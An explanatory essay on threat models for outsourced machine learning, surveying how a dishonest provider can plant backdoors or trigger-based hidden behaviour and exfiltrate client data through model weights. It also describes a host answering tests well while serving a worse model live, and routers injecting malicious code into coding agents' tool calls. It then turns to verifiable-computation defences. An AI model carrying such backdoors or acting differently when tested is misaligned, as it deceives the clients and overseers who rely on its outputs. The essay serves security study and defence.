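# Why security analysis of outsourced machine learning assumes a malicious provider

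## What is outsourced in machine learning and what a threat model says

Outsourced machine learning means paying someone else to build a machine-learning model, run one, or both. The provider does the work, and the client pays for it and relies on the result. An outsider is any other potential attacker, whose only access is what the service gives the public or what a break-in yields. Much of computer security concerns outsiders, but cryptographers who study outsourced computation usually start by assuming that the provider itself may be the attacker. Readers can easily misread this assumption if they don't know what clients hand over or what security researchers mean by assuming an attacker.

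In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside firm, "Snoogle", to build a loan classifier. The classifier takes an applicant's name, age, income and address and the amount requested, and outputs a decision to approve or refuse the loan.

### How a model comes about

A model of this kind is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is the search for weights that make the function's outputs match a set of examples with known answers. The bank's examples might be past applications, each marked with whether the borrower repaid. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, describe training as choosing the weights that minimise the sum of L(F(xᵢ), zᵢ), where F is the function, xᵢ is an example, zᵢ is its right answer, and L measures how far an output is from the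 right answer. Solving this exactly is infeasible for all but very small networks, so trainers start from random weights (random initialisation) and improve them in small steps. Honest trainers who start from different random weights will generally end with different weights, so the bank has no single correct set to compare with what it receives.

Inference means using the finished model on new inputs, here new applicants. Before relying on a model, a client checks how often it gets the right answers on held-out test data, which are examples with known answers that the trainer never sees. In the set-up Gu and colleagues describe, the client accepts the model only if its accuracy on these data reaches a target. The target might come from the contract, the client's knowledge of the field, or a simpler model that the client trained in-house.

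### Four ways to hand over the work

The bank's arrangement is training to order. The client sends its training data and a description of the network it wants, and the provider sends back weights. Clients usually do this because of cost. Gu and colleagues reported that training an image-recognition network often took weeks on many processors, and that two days before a large conference deadline in 2017, the price of one Amazon machine with 16 graphics processors hit its ceiling of $144 an hour. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that clients also buy expertise. A client who could not have designed the training procedure would struggle to say what it means to follow it correctly.

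A client can instead buy a finished model or download one from a public repository, and often retrains part of it for a related task. Retraining a network that recognises American traffic signs to recognise Swedish ones takes far less work than training a new network from scratch. The supplier sees none of the client's data. The client has no first-hand knowledge of how the model was trained, and the available test data often come from the same repository as the model.

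In hosted inference, the provider keeps the model. The client sends each input through an API (an interface that lets one program call another over the network) and receives an output. Businesses commonly use large language models this way.

Resale puts an intermediary between the client and the company that runs the model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes documented channels from shadow APIs. In a documented channel, a registered company is responsible for the service and publishes the route that requests take. A shadow API sells access through the intermediary's own credentials, does not disclose its route to the model, and serves regions that the model's maker has closed off. The buyer has no direct way to verify which model produced an answer. Zhang and colleagues identified 17 shadow APIs in the code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals without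 a transparent identity ran 15 of them, and 11 used open-source software that pools access keys and redirects requests.

The arrangements differ in who ends up holding what:

| Arrangement | Client's data | Weights | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to order | The provider receives the training set; the client keeps the held-out set | Both, after delivery | The provider has the record of training; the client has the record of later use |
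| Finished model | The client keeps all of it | Both | The supplier has the record of training; the client has the record of use |
| Hosted inference | The provider receives every input | The provider only | The provider can log every request; the client has only its own copies |
| Resale | The reseller receives every input, and so does any company to which it forwards them | Whichever company runs the model that answers | The reseller and the company behind it can each keep logs |

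### What a threat model contains

A threat model specifies who may attack, what they can do and know, and what must stay protected. Rescorla's *SSL and TLS* uses the example of an unbreakable safe to explain why one is needed. The safe does little to protect papers if their owner takes them out to read in a room where someone has hidden a camera. Whether the papers are secure depends on which attacker the owner had in mind.

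*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Here is how that classification might apply to the bank. The attack happens during training. Snoogle can read the training file, add examples to it, alter the training code, including the random number generator, or write the weights by hand. It knows everything about the training run but nothing about the held-out data. The bank will reject the model if it has the wrong structure or misses the accuracy target.

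This differs from the threat model behind much of internet security. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the internet's technical standards. Its *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model* recounts that in 2003 the IETF adopted a model that gives the attacker nearly complete control of the communications channel and assumes that the machines at either end have not been compromised. The 2003 document that set out this model described protection against a compromised end-system as "extraordinarily difficult". A client that fears its provider has that problem. Encrypting the bank's connection to Snoogle keeps eavesdroppers out, but Snoogle still receives the loan file intact.

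A threat model describes what a provider could do, without predicting what it will do. An analyst who works out what a dishonest Snoogle could do is not accusing Snoogle of anything, just as an engineer who designs a bridge to carry a forty-tonne lorry is not predicting tomorrow's traffic. Goldreich argues in *Foundations of Cryptography* that designers can justify assumptions only about the adversary's computational abilities, not about its particular strategy. Vassilev and colleagues are less strict. They grant that attacks by someone with full knowledge of a system rest on very strong assumptions, and say the main reason to study them is to test systems against the worst case.

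A threat model can still be a poor choice. One that is too narrow leaves the client exposed to the attacks it omits. If it is too broad, the client may take on heavy overhead for protection it did not need, or find that no practical method provides that protection. So how real providers are likely to behave matters when choosing a threat model, even though the model is not a claim about their behavior.

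### What the bank may want protected

The bank may want to get correct results, keep its data secret, and avoid hidden behaviour in the model. Achieving one of these does not guarantee the others.

Correct results, or integrity, means that the client gets the output of the computation it paid for. When a provider trains a classifier to order, the agreed procedure could have produced that classifier from the agreed data. In hosted inference, the answers come from the model the client was billed for, which Zhang and colleagues call "model provenance integrity".

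Secrecy concerns what the provider learns and what others may learn through it. A provider could return a flawless classifier and still leak every applicant's income. It could also keep the data secret and return a wrong result. Homomorphic encryption, for example, lets a provider compute on data it cannot read, but does not by itself show that the provider performed the right computation. *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) uses a separate term, verifiable computation, for methods that let participants confirm the result.

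Hidden behaviour is model behaviour that ordinary use does not reveal. Vassilev and colleagues reasonably class it with integrity violations, but a client has a practical reason to treat it separately, because an accuracy test can help detect other integrity violations but can hardly detect hidden behaviour. Suppose the classifier misbehaves on one application in a billion. Only about one in 100,000 randomly drawn held-out sets of 10,000 cases would contain such an application. The measured accuracy would be correct, but the bank would have learned nothing about the rare case, which someone who knew how to construct it could submit every day. Goldwasser and colleagues make the same point about random spot-checks in general.

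NIST's taxonomy also includes availability, meaning that the client can use the service when needed. Availability plays a small part in arguments about dishonest providers, because a provider can always decline to answer and the client will notice.

How much each goal matters depends on the arrangement. A bank that downloads a finished model and runs it on its own machines faces little risk to the secrecy of its data but considerable risk from hidden behaviour in the model. A bank that sends live applications to a hosted model faces risks to every goal.

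### Four kinds of provider

Researchers use four labels for providers, based on how much they might misbehave. Three come from secure multi-party computation, a branch of cryptography in which parties who do not trust one another compute a joint result. The fourth comes from work that borrowed from economics.

An honest-but-curious provider, also called semi-honest, follows the protocol exactly but tries to learn secrets from what it sees. Snoogle in this role trains the classifier as the bank asked, then searches the loan file, perhaps for well-paid people it could sell something to. Only secrecy is at risk. Evans and colleagues concede that an attacker who merely reads its messages seems exceedingly weak. They defend the model partly because it fits a party that others trust to follow the protocol but whose stored data someone else may later obtain. A thief who copies Snoogle's disks next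 year gets whatever Snoogle could read and kept. Assuming that the provider follows the protocol does not protect data that the protocol itself reveals. If the bank sends its loan file in readable form, Snoogle can obey every instruction and still know what everyone in the file earns.

A covert provider may cheat in any way but wants to avoid detection. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) introduced the class, partly to model companies and political actors that might well cheat but could not risk the embarrassment of being caught. Suppose the contract calls for ten stages of training, and Snoogle fakes one but bills for all ten. If Snoogle must hand over its records of every stage before the bank picks one at random to rerun, the bank has a one in ten chance of catching the fake.

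Aumann and Lindell call this probability the deterrence factor, ε. A protocol has deterrence ε if the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε. In their basic two-party protocol, one side prepares two scrambled copies of the computation and the other opens one at random to inspect it, which gives ε = 1/2. Ten copies raise ε to 9/10. The probability has to be defined per attempt because a firm that cheats in one job out of a hundred can be caught only in that job. A cheater that escapes detection may keep everything it gained.

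A rational provider cheats exactly when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) replaces the good or malicious party of earlier theory with one that maximises its expected reward, and looks for payment rules under which the correct answer earns the most on average. If f(x) is the correct answer on input x and R is the payment, the rule must satisfy E[R(x, f(x))] > E[R(x, y)] for every wrong answer y. In the bank's case, suppose that faking a stage saves Snoogle $40,000 and that the bank's rerun catches it one time in ten. With a penalty of $300,000, the expected loss is $30,000, so Snoogle cheats. Raising the penalty to $500,000 raises the expected loss to $50,000, so Snoogle does the work.

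The covert and rational classes overlap, since Aumann and Lindell also expect a cheat to weigh the risk of exposure against the gain. A covert-security guarantee gives a probability of detection, and the client must judge whether that is enough to deter cheating. To argue from rationality, however, the analyst must know the provider's actual payoffs, including any money that third parties might offer it.

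A malicious provider may depart from the protocol in any way that its computing power allows. In Goldwasser and colleagues' example, Snoogle plants a backdoor in a bank's loan classifier. The backdoor is hidden behaviour that Snoogle can trigger at will using a secret. Snoogle then sells a "profile-cleaning" service that tells customers which trivial details of an application to alter, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the bank's classifier approves the loan. A rational Snoogle might do the same if the fees outweighed the risk. Analysts who assume a malicious provider need not consider its motive, so their analysis also covers a Snoogle whose engineer bears a grudge or whose systems an intruder quietly controls. Cryptographers tend to make this assumption because a guarantee of correct results that holds against every strategy also holds against the strategies of milder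 classes of provider.

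## What a provider can do that an outsider cannot

A malicious provider is worth treating as a separate threat only if it can do harm that outsiders cannot. Outsiders can already do a lot of harm, and four of their attacks make a useful baseline.

### Attacks from outside

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The attacker only needs to submit inputs and see the outputs. An applicant to the imaginary bank could try small changes to a loan application until the classifier approves it. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as bugs in models that nobody has tampered with. The attacker has to search for a flaw that training left by accident.

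Poisoning means slipping harmful examples into the training data. An attacker can do this when trainers collect data from unverified external sources, as the survey *LLM Security* (2025) notes. Such an attacker usually controls a fraction of the data and no other part of the training. In an earlier experiment that Gu and colleagues cite, attackers who poisoned 10% of the data for a jointly trained model could make it misclassify one category 99% of the time. Testing the model on held-out data would probably have exposed the damage.

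Model extraction uses a model's answers to reconstruct its weights. It takes many queries, and Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, note that exact methods work only on small models and need very precise outputs. In membership inference, the attacker must already have a particular record, and looks for signs in the model's outputs that the model was trained on it.

A provider can do all of this and more. The outsider in the table below has not broken in. An intruder who takes over the provider's servers gains the provider's powers, and someone who secretly adds code to a library that the provider or client uses gains some of them.

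| Stage | Outsider | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Can plant examples where the trainer may collect them | Can read, add, relabel or drop any example |
| Training code | No access | Can change any step, including what the finished model stores |
| Order of the data | No access | Can choose which examples the model meets, and when |
| Random coins (the random numbers used in training) | No access | Can choose them, including the starting weights |
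| Architecture (the layout of the network) | Can study it if it is public | Can design it, unless the client has specified it |
| Weights | Can estimate them from answers, or read them if they are public | Can set them by hand |
| Serving | Can send inputs and read the answers | Can change any answer, for any client, at any time |
| Logs | Has a record of its own requests only | Can read, keep, alter or delete the record of everyone's requests |

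Few providers have every power in the right-hand column. A firm that trains a model to order and hands over the weights doesn't serve it, and a firm that only hosts someone else's model didn't train it. But researchers have shown that control of a single stage can be enough for an attack.

### What a dishonest trainer can get past a client

The 2017 *BadNets* experiments were an early test of what a trainer could hide from a client who checks only held-out accuracy. Gu and colleagues began with networks that classify handwritten digits, and used a single bright pixel in the corner of the image as the trigger. They tried all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another. In every case, the network gave the attacker's answer on more than 99.9% of images with the pixel. On ordinary images, its error rate was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained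 network.

They then trained a detector on 8,612 images of American traffic signs, with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. Depending on the sticker's design, the detector misclassified 90% to 94% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained without the trigger. When the researchers put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

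Retraining weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. Gu and colleagues simulated a client adapting the American network to Swedish signs. On signs with the trigger, the adapted network was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one adapted from a network without the backdoor. They then manually strengthened the weights that responded to the trigger, which lowered the figure to 45.1%. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%, compared with 72.7% for the network adapted from one without the backdoor. A client with a high accuracy target might have rejected that version.

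The backdoors came from poisoned examples, which an outsider might also supply. Because the researchers controlled the training, they could also change its settings when an attack failed, and edit the weights afterwards. More recent work suggests that outsiders need very little data. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports on backdoors in adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that specialise a language model. The trigger worked 1.7% of the time with 10 poisoned examples and every time with 25, but each count was run only once, so it is unclear how abrupt the change is. If a few dozen examples are enough, a provider gains little from being able to add thousands. Its advantage is that nobody else can remove the bad examples before they reach the model.

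### Training code that carries data out

*Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) assumes a provider with much less access. The provider writes the training code, but the client runs it on a secured machine with no outside connection. Online marketplaces for algorithms already offered such isolation to reassure clients with sensitive data. The provider sees nothing until the client publishes the finished model or lets people query it.

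The model itself then carries the data out. Networks work about as well when their weights lose some numerical precision, so the last bits of each weight can store other data. One network that Song and colleagues used had 460,000 weights, and ten spare bits in each would hold about 575 kilobytes. One of their text classifiers stored 70% of its 10,000 training documents with no loss of accuracy.

Song and colleagues also showed that a provider who can only query the finished model can extract training data. The code adds meaningless inputs to the training set and gives them labels that encode the data to be stolen. The provider later submits the same inputs and reads back the labels. The researchers recovered 17 complete face photographs this way from a classifier that reported only whether a face was male or female, so each query revealed one bit.

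Data stored in the last digits of a model's weights is lost if the client rounds the weights to save memory. Kim, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem*, avoided this problem with code that writes images into some of the weights and stops training from changing them. They recovered 100 images from each model almost perfectly. The images were degraded but still recognisable after the client had compressed, trimmed or retrained the model.

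The researchers also measured how well an attacker does without taking part in the training. They used three existing methods to try to reconstruct training images from untampered models. On a similarity scale where identical images score 1, the reconstructions of handwritten digits scored between 0.49 and 0.56. The slowest method needed about 49 hours for a batch of face images, whereas reading out the planted images took less than a second. The researchers gave these outside methods an advantage by letting them learn from the private images.

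A client could in principle read the code before running it. Kim and colleagues gave their code to 30 final-year software students who knew little about deep learning, and asked them to train a face-recognition model with it. Five tried to inspect the code, and one found the problem, using a language model that reviews code. Experienced engineers might do better, but clients who outsource because they lack expertise are in much the same position as the students.

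A model can hide a large amount of data. Some medical research platforms let outside researchers train models on patient scans but restrict what data they can export. *High-Capacity Robust Medical Image Exfiltration via Neural Network Weight Replacement* (2026) describes hiding up to 99 three-dimensional brain scans in a 30-megabyte model that still performed its task. In *(A)iSpy* (2026), compromised software in the training system instead leaks the settings of the training run, which a company may guard as closely as its data.

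### The order of the data and the random numbers

A provider that uses the client's own examples, all correctly labelled, can still influence the result through the way it feeds them in. Trainers process examples in small groups called batches, and each batch moves the weights a little. Let θ₁ be the starting weights, η the size of each step, and Lⱼ the loss on batch j. Then ∇Lⱼ is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and ∇²Lⱼ describes how that direction changes as the weights move. After one pass through the batches, the weights are approximately

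θ₁ − η Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σ₍ₖ˂ⱼ₎ ∇²Lⱼ ∇Lₖ

with every term calculated at θ₁. The first sum is the same whatever the order. The double sum pairs each batch only with the batches before it, so it depends on the order. Standard training relies on chance to keep the order from favouring any particular result.

*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks that remove that element of chance. One rearranged examples among batches and cut an image classifier's accuracy from about 90% to about 30% or less, which a client would notice at once. Another, more useful to a dishonest provider, planted a backdoor by training on genuine examples whose combined effect on the weights resembled that of poisoned ones. The model gave the attacker's answer on 91% of images with the trigger when the attacker could see the whole model, and on 68% when the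 attacker could not see it. Ordinary poisoning achieved 99%. The backdoor hardly changed accuracy on clean images.

These 2021 results come from small networks and varied widely across target categories. A different trigger worked at most about a third of the time. Every training example was genuine, so inspecting the data would not have exposed the backdoor. But the researchers had to repeat some examples and leave others out, so a client who could confirm that training used every example exactly once could have caught it.

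Random numbers also set the starting weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some kinds of model, a trainer can follow the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, rig only the random numbers, and still plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions.

### Pretrained models that capture a client's data

A client that downloads a finished model does not send its data to the supplier, but retraining the model on that data can still reveal it to the supplier.

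Feng and Tramèr built pretrained models containing "data traps", parts of the network that respond to very few inputs. When a retraining example sets off a trap, the ordinary training update writes a scaled copy of the example into the trap's weights. The trap then shuts so that later examples cannot overwrite the copy. Anyone who can read the retrained weights can recover the example, and Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of images and sentences this way. The traps reduced accuracy somewhat, and a trap that failed to shut could ruin the model, so they kept the number of traps low.

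Feng and Tramèr also tested differential privacy, a standard protection that adds noise during training. It ensures that adding or removing any one example changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small permitted chance of failure. At ε = 8 the factor is nearly 3,000, which guarantees very little. Some practitioners accept values that high because they expect a real attacker, who sees only the final model, to learn far less than the worst case allows. But when training started from Feng and Tramèr's tampered image models, the actual leak came close to the worst case, even for an attacker who could only query the final model. A value of ε that looks adequate against outsiders may therefore be unsafe when the starting model comes from someone the client does not trust.

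*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) extended the threat to current kinds of language model, again with query access only. Before release, the supplier trains the model to repeat questions from its training data whenever it receives a secret instruction. After a client retrains the model, the same instruction makes it repeat the client's questions too. In tests on four open models with 3 to 32 billion weights, the researchers recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 private questions word for word, and up to 94.9% when they knew how the questions began.

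Some of this leakage would happen without a backdoor. On one of the two data sets, the average match between recovered and real questions was 12% to 19% for models without the backdoor and 25% to 49% for models with it. The attack relies on a common default setting in retraining software, under which the model learns to predict the client's questions as well as the answers. A client who turned that setting off would presumably be much safer.

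### Architecture and serving

Companies that host models often process several users' requests in one batch to make full use of their hardware. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler and Petrov, 2025) introduces network architectures that let information pass between the requests in a batch. An attacker who has supplied such an architecture can pose as an ordinary user, read what other users in the batch send and receive, and dictate the answers they get. The paper also presents a check that examines an architecture and proves that requests cannot affect one another. A host can run this check on a model from an outside supplier, but the host's clients cannot because they never see the architecture.

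A dishonest host needs no such device, since it already handles every request and answer. It can also see the client's tests. The bank could test a delivered classifier on its own computers without revealing the test cases, but if the classifier stays on Snoogle's servers, the bank has to send Snoogle every case. Snoogle might recognise the tests because they arrive together, come from a particular account or repeat a published set of questions. It could then answer them with a good model and use a worse one for live applications, so the bank's results would show only how Snoogle behaves when it thinks the bank is testing it.

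Gold (2026) points out in *Why I Won't Run Untrusted Models in My Coding Agent* that a service can also vary its answers by the client's country or organisation. An outsider who poisons a training set can make the model respond to something in the input, but only the provider can change the answer based on who is asking.

### When answers become commands

A wrong answer to a coding agent can do much more harm than one from the loan classifier, which leads to a single bad loan decision. An agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and gives it tools, such as the ability to edit files or run commands. The model replies with a tool call, and the agent carries it out and sends back the result. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that a coding agent's tools run on the developer's own machine, so a command in a tool call has the same authority as the developer. Gold concludes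 that nobody should use a model or service in a coding agent unless they would just as willingly download and run any program from the same provider.

Outsiders can attack agents too, usually through prompt injection. They hide instructions in a web page or document and hope that the model follows them. The model may refuse, and its maker can train it to refuse more often. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) contrasts this with tampering by a router, a service that passes requests on to one or more model companies. A router can change the answer after the model has produced it, so even a model that behaves perfectly can't protect the agent from receiving an altered answer.

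Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) looked for such tampering in practice in *Your Agent Is Mine*. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, they found that one of 28 paid routers and eight of 400 free ones inserted malicious code into tool calls. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, also describing the study, adds that 17 free routers used cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and that one emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet. The results show that some intermediaries already use these powers, but they are weak evidence about large model companies because more than nine-tenths of the routers sampled were free.

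One of the routers began tampering only after 50 requests, so a client who had tested it with 40 would have found nothing wrong. Another tampered only when the agent was working without human approval on projects in particular programming languages. The same account reports that no major model company signs its tool calls. A digital signature would let an agent detect a router's changes, but it would not protect against a dishonest model company, which could sign malicious commands too.

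### Why defences against outsiders fail

Many common defences put a barrier between the attacker and the system. A provider that operates the barrier can bypass it.

Encryption in transit does not hide the bank's loan file from Snoogle, or a client's prompts from a router. The router decrypts what the client sends, then forwards it to the model company over a separate encrypted connection. Even if both connections are secure, the router can read every prompt and answer.

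Input filters block suspicious requests before they reach the model. A provider that has planted a trigger can set its filter to let the trigger through. If the provider instead changes answers after the model has produced them, an input filter can't prevent it.

Rate limits slow down model extraction and searches for adversarial examples by restricting how many queries each user can make, but they don't constrain the company that enforces them. They can still help when the client enforces them. For instance, a supplier who wrote the training code might have to extract the client's data by querying a service that the client runs. Against the face classifier that Song and colleagues attacked, a limit of 1,000 queries a day would have held the leak to 125 bytes a day, unless the supplier opened more accounts.

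Data cleaning removes poisoned examples before training. *ConfGuard* (2025), a paper on detecting backdoors in language models, treats the provider as the victim in traditional attacks, where outsiders poison its data. Such a provider has good reason to clean thoroughly. A provider that planted the examples itself will leave them in and can still report that it cleaned the data. If it instead tampered with the order of the examples or the random numbers used in training, even honest cleaning would not help, because there would be no poisoned examples to remove.

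Checksums have a similar limit. In a separate 2024 paper also titled *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen and colleagues recommend that makers of pretrained models publish these short codes so that people can confirm they downloaded the file the maker released. This would make it harder for an impostor to pass off a modified copy, but the checksum will still match if the maker planted the backdoor before release.

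## The cryptographers' case for a guarantee that holds against any provider

Because a provider can bypass any defence it operates, cryptographers who study outsourced computation look for a check the client can run on its own machine. The check should accept correct results and almost never accept wrong ones, however they were produced. In their view, a client should not have to judge a provider's honesty, competence or interests before relying on its work.

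Cryptographers also want a mathematical proof that the check works, because experience gives little evidence that it does. *Mathematical Foundations of Modern Cryptography* points out that using a security system has "no observable outcome" other than the guarantee that nobody will crack it. A bank can compare a classifier's predictions with later repayments, but it can't count the forgeries it failed to notice.

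### How proofs became a way to check paid work

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) replaced the traditional written proof, which a reader checks line by line, with a conversation between a prover and a verifier. The prover claims that a statement is true, and the verifier, which has limited computing power, questions the prover. The verifier flips coins to choose its questions and tolerates a tiny chance of error.

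One of their examples concerns squares in modular arithmetic. A number y is a square modulo x if some z² leaves the same remainder as y when divided by x. Suppose the prover claims that y is not a square modulo x. The verifier picks a random z that shares no factor with x, secretly flips a coin, and sends the remainder of either z² or yz². The prover must say which it received. If the claim is true, yz² is never a square, so a prover with enough computing power can always tell. If the claim is false, both choices produce random squares, and no prover can do better than guessing. The chance that a false claim passes 40 rounds is about one in a trillion.

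This reasoning holds whatever the prover wants and however it works. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff observed that the verifier need not trust the prover or know its program, as long as the verifier can trust its own coin tosses. Babai independently devised a similar system, the Arthur-Merlin game, in which Merlin, the prover, sees every coin toss made by Arthur, the verifier. Goldwasser and Sipser later showed that the two systems can prove the same statements. So the verifier's coin tosses need not stay secret for this purpose, but the prover must not be able to predict them.

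Merlin, a magician with unlimited computing power, was a poor model for a business. In 1991, Babai, Fortnow, Levin and Szegedy imagined a setup closer to outsourcing, in which one reliable PC monitors "a herd of supercomputers" with unreliable software and untested hardware. Walfish and Blumberg, in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, count their paper among the founding papers of the field. But the method needed some assurance that the prover could not change a very long proof while the verifier was examining it.

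Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017), in *Delegating Computation*, the full version of a paper first presented in 2008, wanted proofs that an honest provider could produce with a reasonable amount of work and a client could check with far less work than the computation itself. They still put no limit on the computing power of a dishonest provider. Their examples included volunteers who lend their home computers to scientific projects, and a sensor that asks a remote mainframe to check the signature on an access card.

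The protocol treats a computation as a stack of layers, each calculated from the one before. The provider begins with a claim about the output. In each round, the client's random questions reduce a claim about one layer to a claim about the layer before it. If the provider's first claim is false, then with high probability it will have to make another false claim in the next round, and so on back to the input, where the client can check the last claim itself. Each claim needs to cover only a single number because it concerns an encoding of the layer in which changing one value changes almost every entry. The client's work grows with the number of layers, so the method suits computations that can be split into many parallel parts.

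Gennaro, Gentry and Parno (2009), in *Non-Interactive Verifiable Computing*, considered clients who want "untrusted workers" to compute the same function on many inputs. The client first does some one-time work, about as much as computing the function once. After that, the worker returns each result with a proof, and the time to check the proof grows only with the length of the result. The scheme also hides the inputs and results from the worker.

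This scheme gives up protection against provers with unlimited computing power. *Improved Delegation of Computation using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Chung, Kalai and Vadhan, 2010) distinguishes a proof, which no strategy can cheat, from an argument, which no computationally feasible strategy can cheat. Efficient proofs exist only for some computations, roughly those with few layers or modest memory needs. For the rest, designers use arguments and assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any real provider to solve.

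### Completeness and soundness

Suppose the client wants f(x), the result of computation f on input x, and the provider returns y. Let V be the client's checking procedure and P the procedure that an honest provider follows. P* stands for any procedure at all. The following definitions adapt those of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, with probabilities taken over V's coin flips:

- **Completeness:** if y = f(x), then Pr[V accepts after interacting with P] ≥ c.
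- **Soundness:** if y ≠ f(x), then for every strategy P*, Pr[V accepts after interacting with P*] ≤ s.

The conventional values are 2/3 for c and 1/3 for s, but the exact values matter little because the client can repeat the check. The 2008 protocol accepts every correct result from an honest provider and accepts a wrong one at most half the time. If the client runs it 40 times and rejects the result if any run fails, the chance of accepting a wrong result falls to about one in a trillion.

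A check needs both completeness and soundness to be useful, because a V that accepts everything is complete and a V that rejects everything is sound. Completeness covers only the honest procedure P, so it doesn't guarantee that V will accept a provider that departs from the protocol, even if the provider's result is correct. Soundness covers every P*, including strategies that nobody has thought of yet. P* may depend on every detail of V's design and react to each question as it arrives. It may also make random choices, but this doesn't help, because a randomised strategy is a mixture of fixed ones and can do no better than the best of them.

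Soundness requires each cheating strategy to fail for most of the client's coin flips, but a given set of flips need not defeat every strategy. In most useful protocols, a provider that knew the flips in advance could find a false answer that passes, so it must commit to an answer before it learns them.

### Checking a matrix product

Suppose a client sends a provider two matrices, A and B, each with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and gets back a matrix C that is supposed to be their product. Matrix multiplications like this make up much of the arithmetic in a neural network. C has about 16.8 million entries, each the sum of 4,096 products, so computing it by the ordinary method takes about 69 billion multiplications.

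The client could recompute 1,000 of the matrix's 16.8 million entries, chosen at random. If 1% of the entries are wrong and the errors are scattered at random, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%. If the provider has changed a single entry, the chance of finding it is about 0.006%. To catch that one change with 99% probability, the client would have to recompute 99% of the matrix.

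Freivalds published a better check in the 1970s. The client draws a vector r of 4,096 random numbers, multiplies B by r, and multiplies A by the result. It also multiplies C by r. If C = AB, then A(Br) = Cr, so the client accepts C if the two sides match and rejects it if they differ. The check takes three multiplications of a matrix by a vector, or about 50 million ordinary multiplications, roughly 1,400 times fewer than recomputing C.

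To see how often a wrong answer passes, suppose that all the arithmetic takes place modulo a prime number p, and that the client draws each entry of r uniformly from the p possible values. Let D = C − AB be the matrix of errors. The client accepts exactly when Dr = 0. If C is wrong, some row of D contains a nonzero entry dⱼ, and for that row the client accepts only if

d₁r₁ + d₂r₂ + … + dₙrₙ = 0.

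For any values of the other entries of r, exactly one of the p possible values of rⱼ satisfies this equation. A wrong C therefore passes with probability at most 1/p. When p is the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, this probability is less than one in two billion billion.

| Check | Multiplications | Chance of missing scattered errors in 1% of entries | Chance of missing one chosen error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute everything | 69 billion | None | None |
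| Recompute 1,000 random entries | 4 million | 0.004% | 99.994% |
| Freivalds' check, p = 2⁶¹ − 1 | 50 million | At most 1/p | At most 1/p |

The calculation assumes only that D has a nonzero entry, so the bound holds even if the provider has unlimited computing power and studied Freivalds' check for years before choosing C.

But the client must draw r after the provider has fixed C. If the provider learns r first, it can compute the correct product, pick any row, add r₂ to the first entry and subtract r₁ from the second. The resulting error contributes r₂r₁ − r₁r₂ = 0 to the client's test, so the altered matrix always passes, even though it is wrong unless r₁ and r₂ are both zero. If the client draws r after receiving C, the provider would need an error that cancels out for nearly all vectors, and the proof shows that no such error exists.

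*Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a longstanding challenge to remove even part of the randomness while staying faster than matrix multiplication. Neural networks usually work with rounded numbers, so honest machines can return slightly different answers. The client therefore has to tolerate small differences, and a provider can hide small errors among them. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Mascagni, Ji and Li) draws the vector from a bell-curve distribution instead of a finite set. Proof systems for whole neural networks require far more computation than this check on one product.

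### Motives and strategies that nobody listed

SETI@home sent recorded radio signals to volunteers' computers, which searched them for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. Zandonella (2001) reported in *New Scientist* that some volunteers cheated to appear among the top performers on the project's website. The project didn't pay them, so a designer who assumed that people cheat only for money would have overlooked them.

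The ways a provider could cheat are even harder to list than its reasons for cheating. Goldreich (2019), in *On the Foundations of Cryptography*, says that trying to list all undesired situations is infeasible and prone to error. He recommends defining how the system would behave in an ideal world and requiring the real system to match. Walfish and Blumberg make a similar point by comparison with spam filtering, where defenders try to describe what bad messages look like. A client who uses Freivalds' check needs no description of bad matrices, because only one matrix is the right answer and the check works the same way against all others.

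The argument works well for matrix products, because anyone can state exactly what the right answer is, but less well for training. For proof-based checking, Walfish and Blumberg require the client to know the program, the input (or a digest of it) and the claimed output. A bank that asks Snoogle for "a good loan classifier" has not specified a program. If Snoogle chooses the training method, a proof that it followed its own method may be of little use to the bank.

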